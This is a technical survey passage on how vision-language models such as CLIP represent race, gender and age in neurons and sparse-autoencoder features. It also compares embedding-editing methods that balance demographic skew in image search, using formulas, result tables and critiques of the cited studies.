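Controlled pictures show how a model's scores change when a face changes, but not where the information is in the network. So some researchers have looked for race, gender and age in single neurons. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and it produces a number, called its activation, for each picture. If one neuron had a high activation for women and for nothing else, gender would be localised in that neuron.

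### Neurons that respond to a theme

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined a late layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most, used a program to generate pictures that activated it strongly, and tested it on pictures of printed English words.

Many neurons responded to one theme in several forms. For example, one responded to spiders, the printed word "spider" and Spider-Man. The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not yet interpret the remaining 6%.

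Some neurons detect gender or age, but race mostly appears in neurons for regions of the world. A region neuron responds to the names of the region's countries and cities, to its buildings, clothes and wildlife, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the neurons are regional, or up to 8% under a looser definition.

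One model had three neurons for different parts of Africa. The researchers studied the "East Africa" neuron by labelling more than 400 pictures without knowing how strongly each had activated it. The name is approximate, since the neuron responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", which names a West African country. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to depend mostly on ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, while almost any picture of a person is weak evidence. A classifier using only this neuron would therefore pick out mostly national symbols at a high cut-off, and many people of African descent at a lower one.

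OpenAI's account of the work lists several harmful associations. A "Middle East" neuron was linked with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and another neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. This last neuron may have contributed to errors like those in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, where CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces more often than to faces of other groups, but its existence doesn't establish that. Switching the neuron off and repeating the audit on the same version of CLIP would test this directly.

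The link between Islam and terrorism also appeared in the activations of the whole layer. Goh and colleagues recorded these activations for pictures of printed words, then subtracted the average over 10,000 words. The result for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest for any word that did not contain "terror". All pictures of black text on a white background have similar activations, so the similarity of 0.98 between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" without the subtraction means little.

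Searching for neurons can also miss what a model has learned. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron. Nor did they find a simple combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city" that would explain this ability. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape. Every version of CLIP had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to represent it with a neuron for Europe. The absence of a neuron for a racial group is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent that group.

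Goh and colleagues studied a layer before CLIP's final embedding and found its single neurons easier to interpret than random directions. In that layer, a function called ReLU sets every negative activation to zero, one neuron at a time. Rotating the layer would change which values become zero, whereas rotating CLIP's final embeddings would not change its loss. The layer's individual neurons therefore matter in a way that the individual numbers of the final embedding do not.

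A neuron's activations don't reveal what the model uses it for, so later researchers switched off parts of models. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three generative models with questions about 25 cultural groups. Switching off selected neurons mainly worsened answers about the culture they were selected for. Other studies tested attention heads in CLIP's image encoder. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* identified "expert" heads for gender and ethnicity, and reduced both kinds of bias by replacing their output or setting it to zero. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* ranked heads by their sensitivity to demographic concepts, then checked the ranking by replacing a head's output with its average.

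These results show that some units matter more than others for a category, but not that the category is confined to those units. *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity in text-only language models was spread over many units, in a pattern that differed considerably among three models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

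A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several concepts, which may be why one CLIP neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to separate these mixed concepts. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each embedding as a sum of the features that apply to it.

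Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder takes an embedding *x*, subtracts a typical embedding $b_{\text{pre}}$, and computes one activation for each feature. ReLU sets negative activations to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding by multiplying each feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by that feature's activation and adding the results to $b_{\text{pre}}$.

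In the simplest version, the SAE's training loss is

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a chosen number λ. This penalty encourages sparsity by pushing most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the remaining ones below their proper size. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations, so it allows the same number of features for a plain portrait as for a crowded street.

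The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, combines several values of *k*. It rebuilds each embedding from a small set of its strongest features, then from larger and larger sets, and adds up the errors:

$$L=\sum_i \alpha_i\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight given to its error. In an invented example, let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be (1, 1) and *x* be (5, 5). The feature (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5, and the feature (1, 0) has an activation of 1. Together they rebuild the embedding exactly, since (1, 1) + (3, 4) + (1, 0) = (5, 5). The stronger feature alone gives (4, 5), with a squared error of 1. A TopK network with *k* = 2 would have zero loss here, but a Matryoshka network would also count the error at *k* = 1, so training would push its strongest feature to be useful alone. In practice,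 this encourages broad features first and finer details later.

Zaigrajew and colleagues applied the method to a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 768 numbers, using 6,144 features. One variant preserved about 99% of the variation among embeddings of ordinary photographs, with 83% of the features off for a typical picture. About 1,050 features were still on, more than the count of numbers in the embedding. The researchers think the weakest activations serve to make the reconstruction accurate and don't carry meaning. A picture's description can therefore be sparse, in that it uses a small share of the features, and still be long.

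### Features with names, and a gender classifier

The features come without names, so Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each feature's direction with CLIP's text embeddings of common caption words. They accepted a word as a feature's name only if its cosine similarity with the feature was above 0.42 and more than twice that of the next-best word. Of the 6,144 features, 140 (about 2%) received names, including "smile", "ireland" and "germany".

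The other 98% may still be meaningful. The word list contains near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good feature for blue could fail because its second-best word fits almost as well as its best. Features can also only receive names from the list. These names are text axes applied to single features, so they depend on wording in the same way.

The researchers then used the named features to examine a single-layer gender classifier. They trained it on CLIP's embeddings of CelebA pictures, and it identified the labelled gender almost perfectly. They raised the activation of one feature at a time in the embedding of one woman's picture, rebuilt the embedding, and ran the classifier again. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction toward male, and raising "blonde" moved it toward female. The pattern was the same for a man's picture, and the associations also appeared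 in the statistics for the wider collection.

Because the classifier has a single layer, the effect on its score before conversion to a probability is easy to calculate. If the classifier's weights are *w* and the feature's direction is *d*, raising the activation by an amount Δ changes that score by

$$\Delta\,(w\cdot d)$$

The experiment therefore measures how closely the classifier's gender direction aligns with the direction for beards or blond hair. Zaigrajew and colleagues also treat the level at which the predicted probability stops changing as a sign of how strong the association is. This is less convincing, because a probability has to level off somewhere between 0 and 1. The dot product $w\cdot d$ would be a more direct measure.

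Beards are a reliable sign of gender, but the classifier also seems to have learned from its training pictures of celebrities to use hair colour and glasses, which are not reliable. Its gender direction therefore draws on several features that have other meanings. This is evidence against localisation, at least for the gender information that a probe uses.

### Race and profession in text embeddings

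An SAE could help separate a category from other content even if it does not represent the category in just one feature. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, tested this on CLIP's text embeddings by measuring how much a classifier for professions also picks up about race or gender. They combined 100 professions with either seven race labels or two genders in 20 sentence templates, such as "A portrait of a {race} {profession}." Every combination appeared equally often, so profession did not predict race or gender.

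They first trained a linear probe to identify the profession. For each sentence, this probe produces 100 scores, one per profession. They then trained another probe to identify race or gender from those 100 scores alone. If it succeeds, the profession scores contain information about race or gender. The disentanglement score compares its accuracy with that of a probe trained directly on the embedding:

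$$D=1-\frac{\text{acc}_{b\leftarrow p}-\text{chance}}{\text{acc}_b-\text{chance}}$$

Here $\text{acc}_{b\leftarrow p}$ is the accuracy of predicting race or gender from the profession scores, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the accuracy of predicting it from the full embedding. *D* is 1 if the profession scores contain no information about the category, and 0 if they contain as much as the full embedding does.

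For race in the smaller of two CLIP models, ViT-B/16, the accuracy was 0.957 from the profession scores and 1.000 from the embedding. With seven labels, chance is 1/7, or 0.143. The score is therefore

$$D=1-\frac{0.957-0.143}{1.000-0.143}\approx 0.05$$

When an SAE's activations replaced the embedding, the accuracy from the profession scores fell to 0.755 and *D* rose to 0.29. The table gives the scores for both models as percentages, calculated in the same way.

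| Category and model | CLIP embedding | SAE activations |
|---|---|---|
| Race, ViT-B/16 | 5 | 29 |
| Race, ViT-L/14 | 6 | 34 |
| Gender, ViT-B/16 | 15 | 40 |
| Gender, ViT-L/14 | 30 | 50 |

Guimard and colleagues report that the SAE improves the score by 5.6 to 5.7 times for race and 1.7 to 2.6 times for gender. The ratio for race is large partly because the score started very low. Even with the SAE, a probe could identify a person's race, out of seven categories, from the profession scores about three quarters of the time.

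The profession probe was right for at least 99% of sentences in every test, whatever the race or gender, so a low score also doesn't mean that race influenced which profession the probe chose. The information lay in small differences among the probe's scores, which did not affect its answers.

A low disentanglement score also doesn't rule out separate directions. Suppose each text embedding were exactly the sum of one part for race and one for profession, as in Trager and colleagues' additive model, and the two sets of parts did not overlap. Some weights would then read the profession and ignore race completely, giving a *D* of 1. Ordinary probe training doesn't favor those weights, because race does not interfere with predicting the profession. The score therefore describes the weights a probe learns, and other weights might separate race and profession better in the same embeddings.

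The SAE has 16,384 features, while the smaller model's embedding has 512 dimensions. Some of the improvement could come from this larger size, which gives the probe more ways to identify a profession. Expanding the embeddings to the same size with a random network would show how much of the gain depends on the learned features. The experiment also used sentences that named race and gender. Pictures could give a different result, because a photograph has no separate word for a person's race.

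### Switching off "social neurons"

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, looked for features representing race, gender and age in an SAE trained on FairFace pictures. They call these features "neurons", although they are learned dictionary entries, not units of CLIP itself.

Training the SAE required no labels, but An and colleagues used labels to choose the features. For each labelled group, such as women, they listed the features that were active for at least 90% of the group's pictures. They removed any feature that also passed this test for another group in the same category. From the remaining features, they chose the one with the highest average activation. This gives one "social neuron" for each gender, race label and age band that has a qualifying feature.

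The rule does not require a feature to respond to only one group. A feature that is on for 91% of women and 89% of men meets the rule for women but not for men, so it could be chosen as the "female" neuron. Ranking by average activation doesn't prevent this, because it uses only activations within the chosen group.

To test the features, the researchers set their activations to zero and rebuilt the embedding. They mixed the result $\hat{v}$ with the original embedding *v*:

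$$v'=\alpha\hat{v}+(1-\alpha)v$$

With α = 1, the rebuilt embedding fully replaces the original. They then searched FairFace with neutral phrases and measured Max Skew for each category. The table gives Max Skew, multiplied by 100, for CLIP's image encoder with full replacement. Lower values mean more balanced search results.

| Skew measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
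|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

An and colleagues conclude that switching off the features for one attribute selectively reduces bias on that attribute. The results support this for race and age. Switching off the race features lowered racial skew by 14.1 points compared with switching off random features, but barely changed age skew and slightly raised gender skew. Switching off the age features affected age skew most.

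The researchers describe the gender neurons as specific to gender, but the results don't support this. The gender features lowered gender skew by only 0.1 points more than random features did, while the age features lowered it by 1.4. The gender features had almost no effect on race, age or gender itself.

An and colleagues attribute the effect of the age features to an overlap between age and gender. FairFace's test pictures are balanced by gender overall but not within each age band, and 10 of the 25 age features they examined responded mainly to one gender. CLIP may also represent gender with more features than the search selected, as the CelebA experiment with beards and hair suggests. This test turned off only two gender features, compared with up to seven for race. In CLIP's text encoder, gender features were more specific and had almost no effect on age, possibly because text can include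 gender as a separate word, while a face shows gender and age together.

### The effect of rebuilding the embedding

Rebuilding the embedding changes the search results even when the features turned off are chosen at random. Gender skew fell from 18.8 before any edit to 10.6 with random features off, so almost all of the improvement with the gender features came from rebuilding the embedding.

The reconstruction also damages other content. On ImageNette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 59.1% with full replacement, which is unsurprising because the SAE was trained only on faces. This damage could itself make search results look fairer. If an embedding no longer carries enough information to match a phrase, the results become closer to a random selection, which has little gender skew when the collection is gender-balanced.

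The researchers' preferred setting is α = 0.6, which keeps 40% of the original embedding and gives an ImageNette accuracy of 97.5%. At this setting, gender skew was between 13.8 and 14.1 no matter which features were turned off, even random ones. The race and age features still had specific effects. Racial skew was 55.8 with the race features off, compared with 61.0 with random features off. Age skew was 83.2 with the age features off, compared with 95.8 with random features off.

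A separate analysis in the same paper fits this pattern. Switching off gender, age or race features reduced gender skew by 8.0%, 8.1% and 7.9% respectively. Such similar reductions would be expected if most of the effect on gender came from rebuilding the embedding. Switching off the race features reduced racial skew by 6.4%, less than it reduced gender skew.

An and colleagues found similar evidence when they applied the method to InternVL2, a generative model. They asked it questions about ambiguous pictures, where the right answer is that one cannot tell. Without the edit, it answered 83.8% of the gender questions and 43.1% of the age questions correctly. With full replacement, accuracy rose to 87.87% and 48.51%, and these figures were identical whether the researchers switched off gender features or age features. They acknowledge that the features are less specific in this model. A test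 with random features would show whether the choice of features mattered at all.

Localisation also requires that the chosen features carry most of the information about a category. In CLIP's fully rebuilt embeddings, a classifier still identified gender correctly 92.7% of the time, down from 95.9%, and race 62.6%, down from 71.0%. Much of the information must therefore lie outside the features the researchers switched off. The search found features that affect racial balance, but it did not show that CLIP stores race in one place.

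### A search limited to its labels

An and colleagues chose their race features by comparing FairFace's seven groups, so the search could only return features for those groups. If CLIP divides faces differently, the method may discard features that reflect those divisions. For example, a feature that is on for 95% of both East Asian and Southeast Asian faces would be rejected because it does not distinguish the two labels. Yet a broader "Asian" category might fit the embeddings better, since merging those two labels raises CLIP's accuracy with phrases.

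Testing the features on FairFace has a related weakness, because FairFace contains only faces. A region neuron like those Goh and colleagues found responds to flags and place names as well as faces, but on FairFace it would look like a pure race feature. An and colleagues illustrate their features with the FairFace pictures that activate them most, which can't rule this out. The training collection also influences what a feature means. When An and colleagues trained an SAE on CelebA instead, one "female" feature also responded to hairstyle.

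The researchers also tested the method on two other image collections, where average gender skew fell from 18.2 to 12.1. They take this as proof that the features represent a universal demographic concept. The result shows that the method has an effect beyond FairFace, but without a comparison with random features, the drop could again come mostly from the reconstruction. The result also concerns gender, for which the choice of features mattered least.

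Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how often it finds a group's "neuron" by chance. Suppose someone divided FairFace at random into seven groups, and a feature was on for 90% of all the pictures. By chance, the rate would be slightly above 90% in some groups and slightly below in others. The probability that it would be above 90% in exactly one group is about 7/128, or 5%, and the feature would then qualify as that random group's "neuron".

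Researchers can avoid labelled pictures, but this does not remove the problem. In their method for changing embeddings, Guimard and colleagues choose features with 20 written captions for each group. For each feature *j*, they compute

$$S_{\text{bias}}(j)=\max_c\,\min\left(S^c_{\text{gen}}(j),\,S^c_{\text{spec}}(j)\right)$$

For a group *c*, $S^c_{\text{gen}}$ is the share of neutral sentences that activate the feature less than the group's captions typically do. $S^c_{\text{spec}}$ is the same share for captions about the other groups. If a feature's typical activation on captions about women is higher than its activation on 95% of neutral sentences but only 60% of captions about men, its score for women is the lower value, 0.60. This graded score avoids the sharp cut-off at 90% and penalises features that respond to people in general, but someone still has to supply the list of groups.

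Using CLIP's own similarity scores to choose features has not worked well so far. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried this with 16,384 features in a study of gender bias in hair-colour classification, and found that the scores did not pick out the relevant features. Sorting features by what they respond to before comparing them with demographic labels would be closer to Goh and colleagues' approach. People would still have to name the features, but the groups would not be fixed in advance. Researchers could then use pictures of flags, buildings and clothes, as well as faces, to check whether region words or FairFace's race labels better describe the same features.

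## Editing embeddings to balance search results

Researchers can change how a category affects search results without finding the features that represent it. They only need to remove the part of an embedding that makes one group rank higher than another. The simplest edit deletes a direction. For an embedding *e* and a direction *u* of length 1, the edited embedding is

$$e'=e-(u\cdot e)\,u$$

Its score on *u* is exactly 0. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the same edit to remove a gender direction from pictures of faceless workers.

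The edit also changes every direction that isn't at right angles to *u*. Suppose the vector for "nurse" has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with *u*, the direction for "woman". Removing the part along *u* leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$. Even after rescaling to length 1, this vector has a cosine of only 0.8 with the original. If the cosine between "nurse" and "woman" were 0.1, the vector would keep 0.995 of its length. The edit therefore distorts content that users want to keep more when that content overlaps more with the category.

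To delete several directions at once, researchers put them in the columns of a matrix *U* and multiply each embedding by

$$P=I-U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

Here *I* leaves an embedding unchanged, and the second term picks out the part that is a combination of *U*'s columns. Most methods edit only the search phrase. For a phrase embedding *t* and a picture embedding *x*, $x\cdot(Pt)=(Px)\cdot(Pt)$, so deleting directions from the phrase alone gives the same ranking as deleting them from both the phrase and the pictures, as long as the edited picture embeddings are not rescaled.

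### Directions from words

In 2023, Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues proposed a version of this edit for CLIP that needs no training and no labelled pictures. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the columns of *U* are the embeddings of phrases that name the groups, such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man".

These phrases contain more than gender. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that deleting whole phrases also removes content the query needs, so only the difference between them should be deleted. For example, suppose the two phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, and "a photo of a doctor" has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with each. Deleting the difference would leave this query unchanged, because it doesn't lean toward either gender. Deleting both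 phrases would leave only 0.49 of its length, because they share much of its content, such as being a photo of a person.

Guimard and colleagues found a loss of about this size. They applied the projection to phrases such as "a photo of a female doctor" for 100 professions. The edited phrases had an average cosine of only 0.415 with the original gender-neutral phrase. The edit also made the female and male phrases for the same profession less alike, lowering their cosine from 0.956 to 0.916. This could happen if the projection removes much of what the two phrases share but only some of the gender difference, which then makes up more of what is left.

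Even a clean deletion may not balance the results. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, point out that a query at right angles to a gender direction made from words can still be closer to pictures of one gender. Let *d* be the average embedding of men's pictures minus that of women's. Men's average advantage for a query *q* is $q\cdot d$, and after the edit it is

$$q'\cdot d=q\cdot d-(u\cdot q)(u\cdot d)$$

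If the two terms on the right have opposite signs, the edit widens the gap. Suppose *u* points from "woman" to "man", a query gives men an advantage of 0.010, and the query's score on *u* is −0.05, slightly toward "woman". If $u\cdot d$ is 0.20, the edit doubles men's advantage to 0.020. Such mismatches are plausible because association tests on CLIP's text and picture embeddings gave different results.

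### Fitting the edit to each query

BendVLM, a method by Gerych and colleagues, first has a language model add group words to the query, for example turning "a photo of a nurse" into "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". It then removes from the query's embedding the differences between these phrases and the original, along with general phrases for men and women. The gender direction can therefore differ between queries about nurses and queries about babies, whereas using a single direction for all queries assumes that gender is additive.

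BendVLM then uses a collection of pictures with gender labels. For each gender, it takes the 100 pictures most similar to the query. It moves the query as little as possible until its average similarity to both sets is equal. With *d* now standing for the difference between the two sets' average embeddings, the paper's formula for two groups simplifies to

$$z^*\propto z'-\frac{z'\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

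where $z'$ is the query after the first step. This is the simple deletion again, but the direction comes from pictures that resemble the query instead of from words. The method is nonlinear only because the direction changes with the query.

Equal average scores don't guarantee balanced results, because a search returns only the highest-scoring pictures. Suppose scores for pictures of men and women have the same average, but standard deviations of 1.2 and 1. Among pictures that score more than 2 above the average, 68% would show men. BendVLM reduces this problem by comparing only the 100 closest pictures of each gender, which are most likely to appear in the results.

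### Trained and feature-level edits

Hirota and colleagues' method, SANER, adds a small neural network after CLIP's text encoder. They trained it on 170,624 captions about people. For each caption, a program replaced words such as "woman" with "person" and also created female and male versions. The main loss term pushes the embedding of "A person is eating salad" to be equally similar to the embeddings of "A woman is eating salad" and "A man is eating salad". Two smaller terms keep the original captions' embeddings close to their old values and to the embeddings of the matching pictures.

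SANER can therefore keep gender information when the user specifies a gender. Hirota and colleagues tested this by generating images with Stable Diffusion from edited text embeddings. With SANER, every prompt for a female or male worker produced the requested gender. With projection, 58% of the pictures for female prompts and 79% of those for male prompts showed the requested gender.

Guimard and colleagues' method, SEM, edits the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the query. Each feature *j* gets a relevance score, $S_{\text{concept}}$, which is the share of neutral sentences that activate it less than the query does. It also gets the bias score $S_{\text{bias}}$, which is high for features specific to one group. The new activation is

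$$h'_j=M_j h_j+(1-M_j)m_j,\qquad M_j=(1+S_{\text{concept}}-S_{\text{bias}})^2$$

where $m_j$ is the feature's typical activation on neutral sentences. With a relevance of 0.5 and a bias of 0.9, *M* is 0.36, so the activation moves 64% of the way to its neutral value. With both scores at 0.9, it does not change. A feature with more relevance than bias moves further from its neutral value, which strengthens the query's content.

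*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* uses such features only to find a direction. Its method, select-and-project, picks the features whose activations differ most between labelled groups and trains a classifier on them. It then uses the classifier's weights to combine the features' encoder weights into one direction, and removes that direction from every picture's embedding but not from the query's.

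### A partial edit with a guarantee

Lian and colleagues' method deletes only part of the lean toward a group, from both pictures and text. It splits each embedding *e* into a part along the differences between groups, with length *p*, and a part at right angles to them, with length *r*. The edited embedding is

$$e'=\alpha\,\hat e_{\parallel}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat e_{\perp}$$

where the two arrows on the right are those parts rescaled to length 1. Choosing α = *p* changes nothing, and α = 0 is full deletion. The method's solution lies between them, at the point where

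$$\frac{\alpha}{p}=\frac{1-e'\cdot e}{1-r}$$

The left side is the share of the lean that remains. The right side is the similarity to the original that the edit loses, as a share of what full deletion would lose. For an embedding with *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.8, α is about 0.24. The edited embedding keeps 40% of its lean and has a cosine of 0.92 with the original, compared with 0.80 after full deletion. When the lean is 0.1, 38% of it remains. If the method edits the embeddings of both the picture and the phrase, a single gender direction contributes about 15% as much to their similarity as before.

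The guarantee is that the similarity between a picture and a phrase changes by at most $\sqrt{2\ell_I}+\sqrt{2\ell_T}$, where $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$ are 1 minus the cosine between the edited and original embeddings of the picture and the text. This limit is 0.8 in the example with a lean of 0.6, and 0.12 with a lean of 0.1. A difference in similarity of only 0.03 can be enough for CLIP to assign one phrase a much higher probability than another, so the guarantee is too loose to ensure that a ranking stays the same. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that it concerns the geometry of the embeddings and not performance on any task.

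The measured results are much better than this limit suggests. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, unedited CLIP placed the right picture in the top five for 91.0% of captions, compared with 90.4% with Lian and colleagues' method and 84.4% with projection. Their method lowered gender Max Skew from 20.3 to 11.8, while projection lowered it to 14.1. Editing only the text lowered it to 13.3, so most of their method's advantage over projection came from editing the pictures as well.

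### Comparing the methods on gender

An and colleagues compared several methods on FairFace, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The table shows Max Skew for gender, multiplied by 100, for four kinds of search phrase. Stereotype phrases contain words such as "terrorist". The last two rows show results for An and colleagues' own method, which switches off sparse features.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
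|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, earlier papers | 22.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 33.8 |
| CLIP, rerun | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | – |
| BendVLM, rerun | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Features off, pictures | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Features off, text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |

The projection scores match those in the SANER and BendVLM papers, so they should be compared with the first row. Projection improved the balance for adjectives and activities but worsened it for occupations and stereotypes. BendVLM's scores vary little with the kind of phrase, as expected from a method that fits its direction to each query.

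With two groups and equal targets, the larger group's share of the results is

$$0.5\times e^{\text{Max Skew}}$$

Projection's score of 52.0 therefore means that about 84% of the results show one gender, compared with about 55% for BendVLM's score of 9.1. The 84% figure could be off by about five points, because Gerych and colleagues measured the score against FairFace's own gender shares, which are nearly but not exactly equal. They also used the top 500 results, while An and colleagues used the top 1,000.

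Small differences between low scores mean little. About 53% of FairFace's faces are labelled with the more common gender, so a random selection would score about 6. An and colleagues' 7.1 for adjectives and SANER's 7.7 for activities are close to this random baseline.

Projection doesn't always increase skew for stereotypes. In a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, Gerych and colleagues found that projection lowered gender skew from 30.0 to 15.5. The words for gender may match the gender difference between pictures better in that model, but we can't tell from the search results alone.

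### Seven race labels are harder to balance

Several studies used the same method for gender and race. The table gives their results for ViT-B/16 on FairFace, with Max Skew multiplied by 100. "SEM" is the version that uses a list of groups. "Joint removal", Zhang and colleagues' method, trains a network to subtract a category from both pictures and text.

| Method | Gender | Reduction | Race | Reduction |
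|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANER, occupations | 33.7 → 14.5 | 57% | 57.4 → 45.7 | 20% |
| BendVLM, stereotypes | 33.8 → 8.0 | 76% | 80.8 → 55.3 | 32% |
| SEM, stereotypes | 34.6 → 27.7 | 20% | 79.5 → 74.9 | 6% |
| Joint removal | 21.8 → 8.0 | 63% | 52.8 → 35.3 | 33% |

All four methods reduced gender skew by a much larger proportion than racial skew. After BendVLM, the most over-represented gender's share of the search results was 1.08 times its share of the collection, down from 1.40. For the most over-represented racial group, the ratio fell from 2.24 to 1.74. Projection raised racial skew for occupations from 57.4 to 75.3 and left it at 80.8 for stereotypes.

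Part of the difference comes from the measure. Max Skew reports only the most over-represented group, and with seven groups rather than two, one is more likely to be well above its target by chance. Max Skew would average about 15 for seven groups and 3 for two in a random draw of 500 pictures from equally large groups. Subtracting these amounts from BendVLM's scores gives a reduction of about 84% for gender and 39% for race, so chance doesn't explain most of the gap.

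Having more labels also makes the edit itself harder. Balancing two groups requires one condition, that the query be equally similar to both on average. Balancing seven groups requires six such conditions, so the edit may have to delete six directions and, with them, more of the query's content. Gerych and colleagues give an exact formula only for two groups and use a numerical search for more than two.

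The number of labels may not be the only cause, because race and gender differ in other ways. CLIP's response to the word "White" hardly changes between Black and White faces, which makes it harder to build race directions from words. Merging FairFace's race labels into two groups and repeating the tests would help separate these explanations.

Guimard and colleagues also tested a version of SEM that has no list of groups and weakens every feature that is not relevant to the query. It lowered racial skew from 79.5 to 69.1, while the version that names the race labels lowered it to 74.9. Some of the racial imbalance may therefore come from features that respond to the wording of the query and have no specific link to race.

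Balancing search results for one category can make them less balanced for another. Gerych and colleagues edited searches for hair colour to remove gender, then measured the racial balance of the results. Racial Max Skew rose from 60.6 to 82.6 with projection and to 83.7 with BendVLM. (The paper's two column headings appear to be switched, since the other measure is an average of the same logarithms and could not otherwise exceed their maximum.) With only BendVLM's picture-based step, racial Max Skew was 59.4, so the increase came from deleting directions made from words. Those directions may contain racial content, or deleting them may remove something else that had kept race from affecting the ranking.

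Separate scores for race and gender can miss imbalances in combinations of the two. If 100 results show 50 Black women and 50 White men, both categories are balanced, but there are no Black men or White women. Lian and colleagues also measured combined groups. For gender and skin tone together on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, their method lowered Max Skew from 13.4 to 10.1, while with projection it was 13.6.

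### The cost in accuracy

A search that returned random faces would be well balanced but useless. Lian and colleagues note that researchers can't detect this problem with collections such as FairFace, which have labels for demographic groups but not for whether a picture matches the query. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on other tests.

An and colleagues mixed the edited embedding with the original in different proportions. The table shows accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class test, and gender skew on FairFace, for edits to the image encoder and to the text encoder. The starting values differ slightly between the two encoders, so each column is best compared with its own first row.

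| Weight of edited embedding | Accuracy, pictures | Skew, pictures | Accuracy, text | Skew, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 18.8 | 99.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 99.0 | 16.2 | 99.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 97.5 | 14.2 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 88.6 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 10.6 | 87.8 | 13.2 |

For pictures, raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 lowered skew by 4.6 points and accuracy by 2 points. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 lowered skew by another 3.6 points but reduced accuracy by 38.4 points. For text, skew was lowest at 0.6, and raising the weight further made the results both less balanced and less accurate. Accuracy might fall on tasks that require finer distinctions than ImageNette does, even at weights that barely lower accuracy on ImageNette.

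Select-and-project causes a similar loss of performance on a task more closely related to the edited category. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* measured how well CLIP recognised hair colour in CelebA for the group with the worst results. Deleting the gender axis lowered gender Max Skew from 29.4 to 23.5, but it also lowered this group's AUROC from 0.755 to 0.629. Blending the encoder weights before building the axis restored the AUROC to 0.752 and kept a little over half of the improvement in balance. Blending works only for categories with two groups, so it can't yet help with seven race labels.

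Some edits largely avoid these losses. On ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object, SANER lowered CLIP's accuracy only from 65.4% to 65.2%. Zhang and colleagues' joint removal of gender lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 68.1% in their tests, while projection lowered it to 65.1%. Edits can also improve accuracy. When Guimard and colleagues searched CelebA for hair colours, SEM raised the share of correct results from 62.9% to 72.8%, probably because it also strengthens the query's content, but gender skew fell only from 40.9 to 39.5. Combining SEM with BendVLM gave 75.0% correct results and a skew of 15.8.

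Individual results can also get worse even when average scores improve. Gerych and colleagues tested BendVLM on a system that writes captions from CLIP embeddings, using 20 pictures that had received harmful captions. They judged six captions less harmful after the edit, three more harmful and eleven no different.

### Which shares count as balanced

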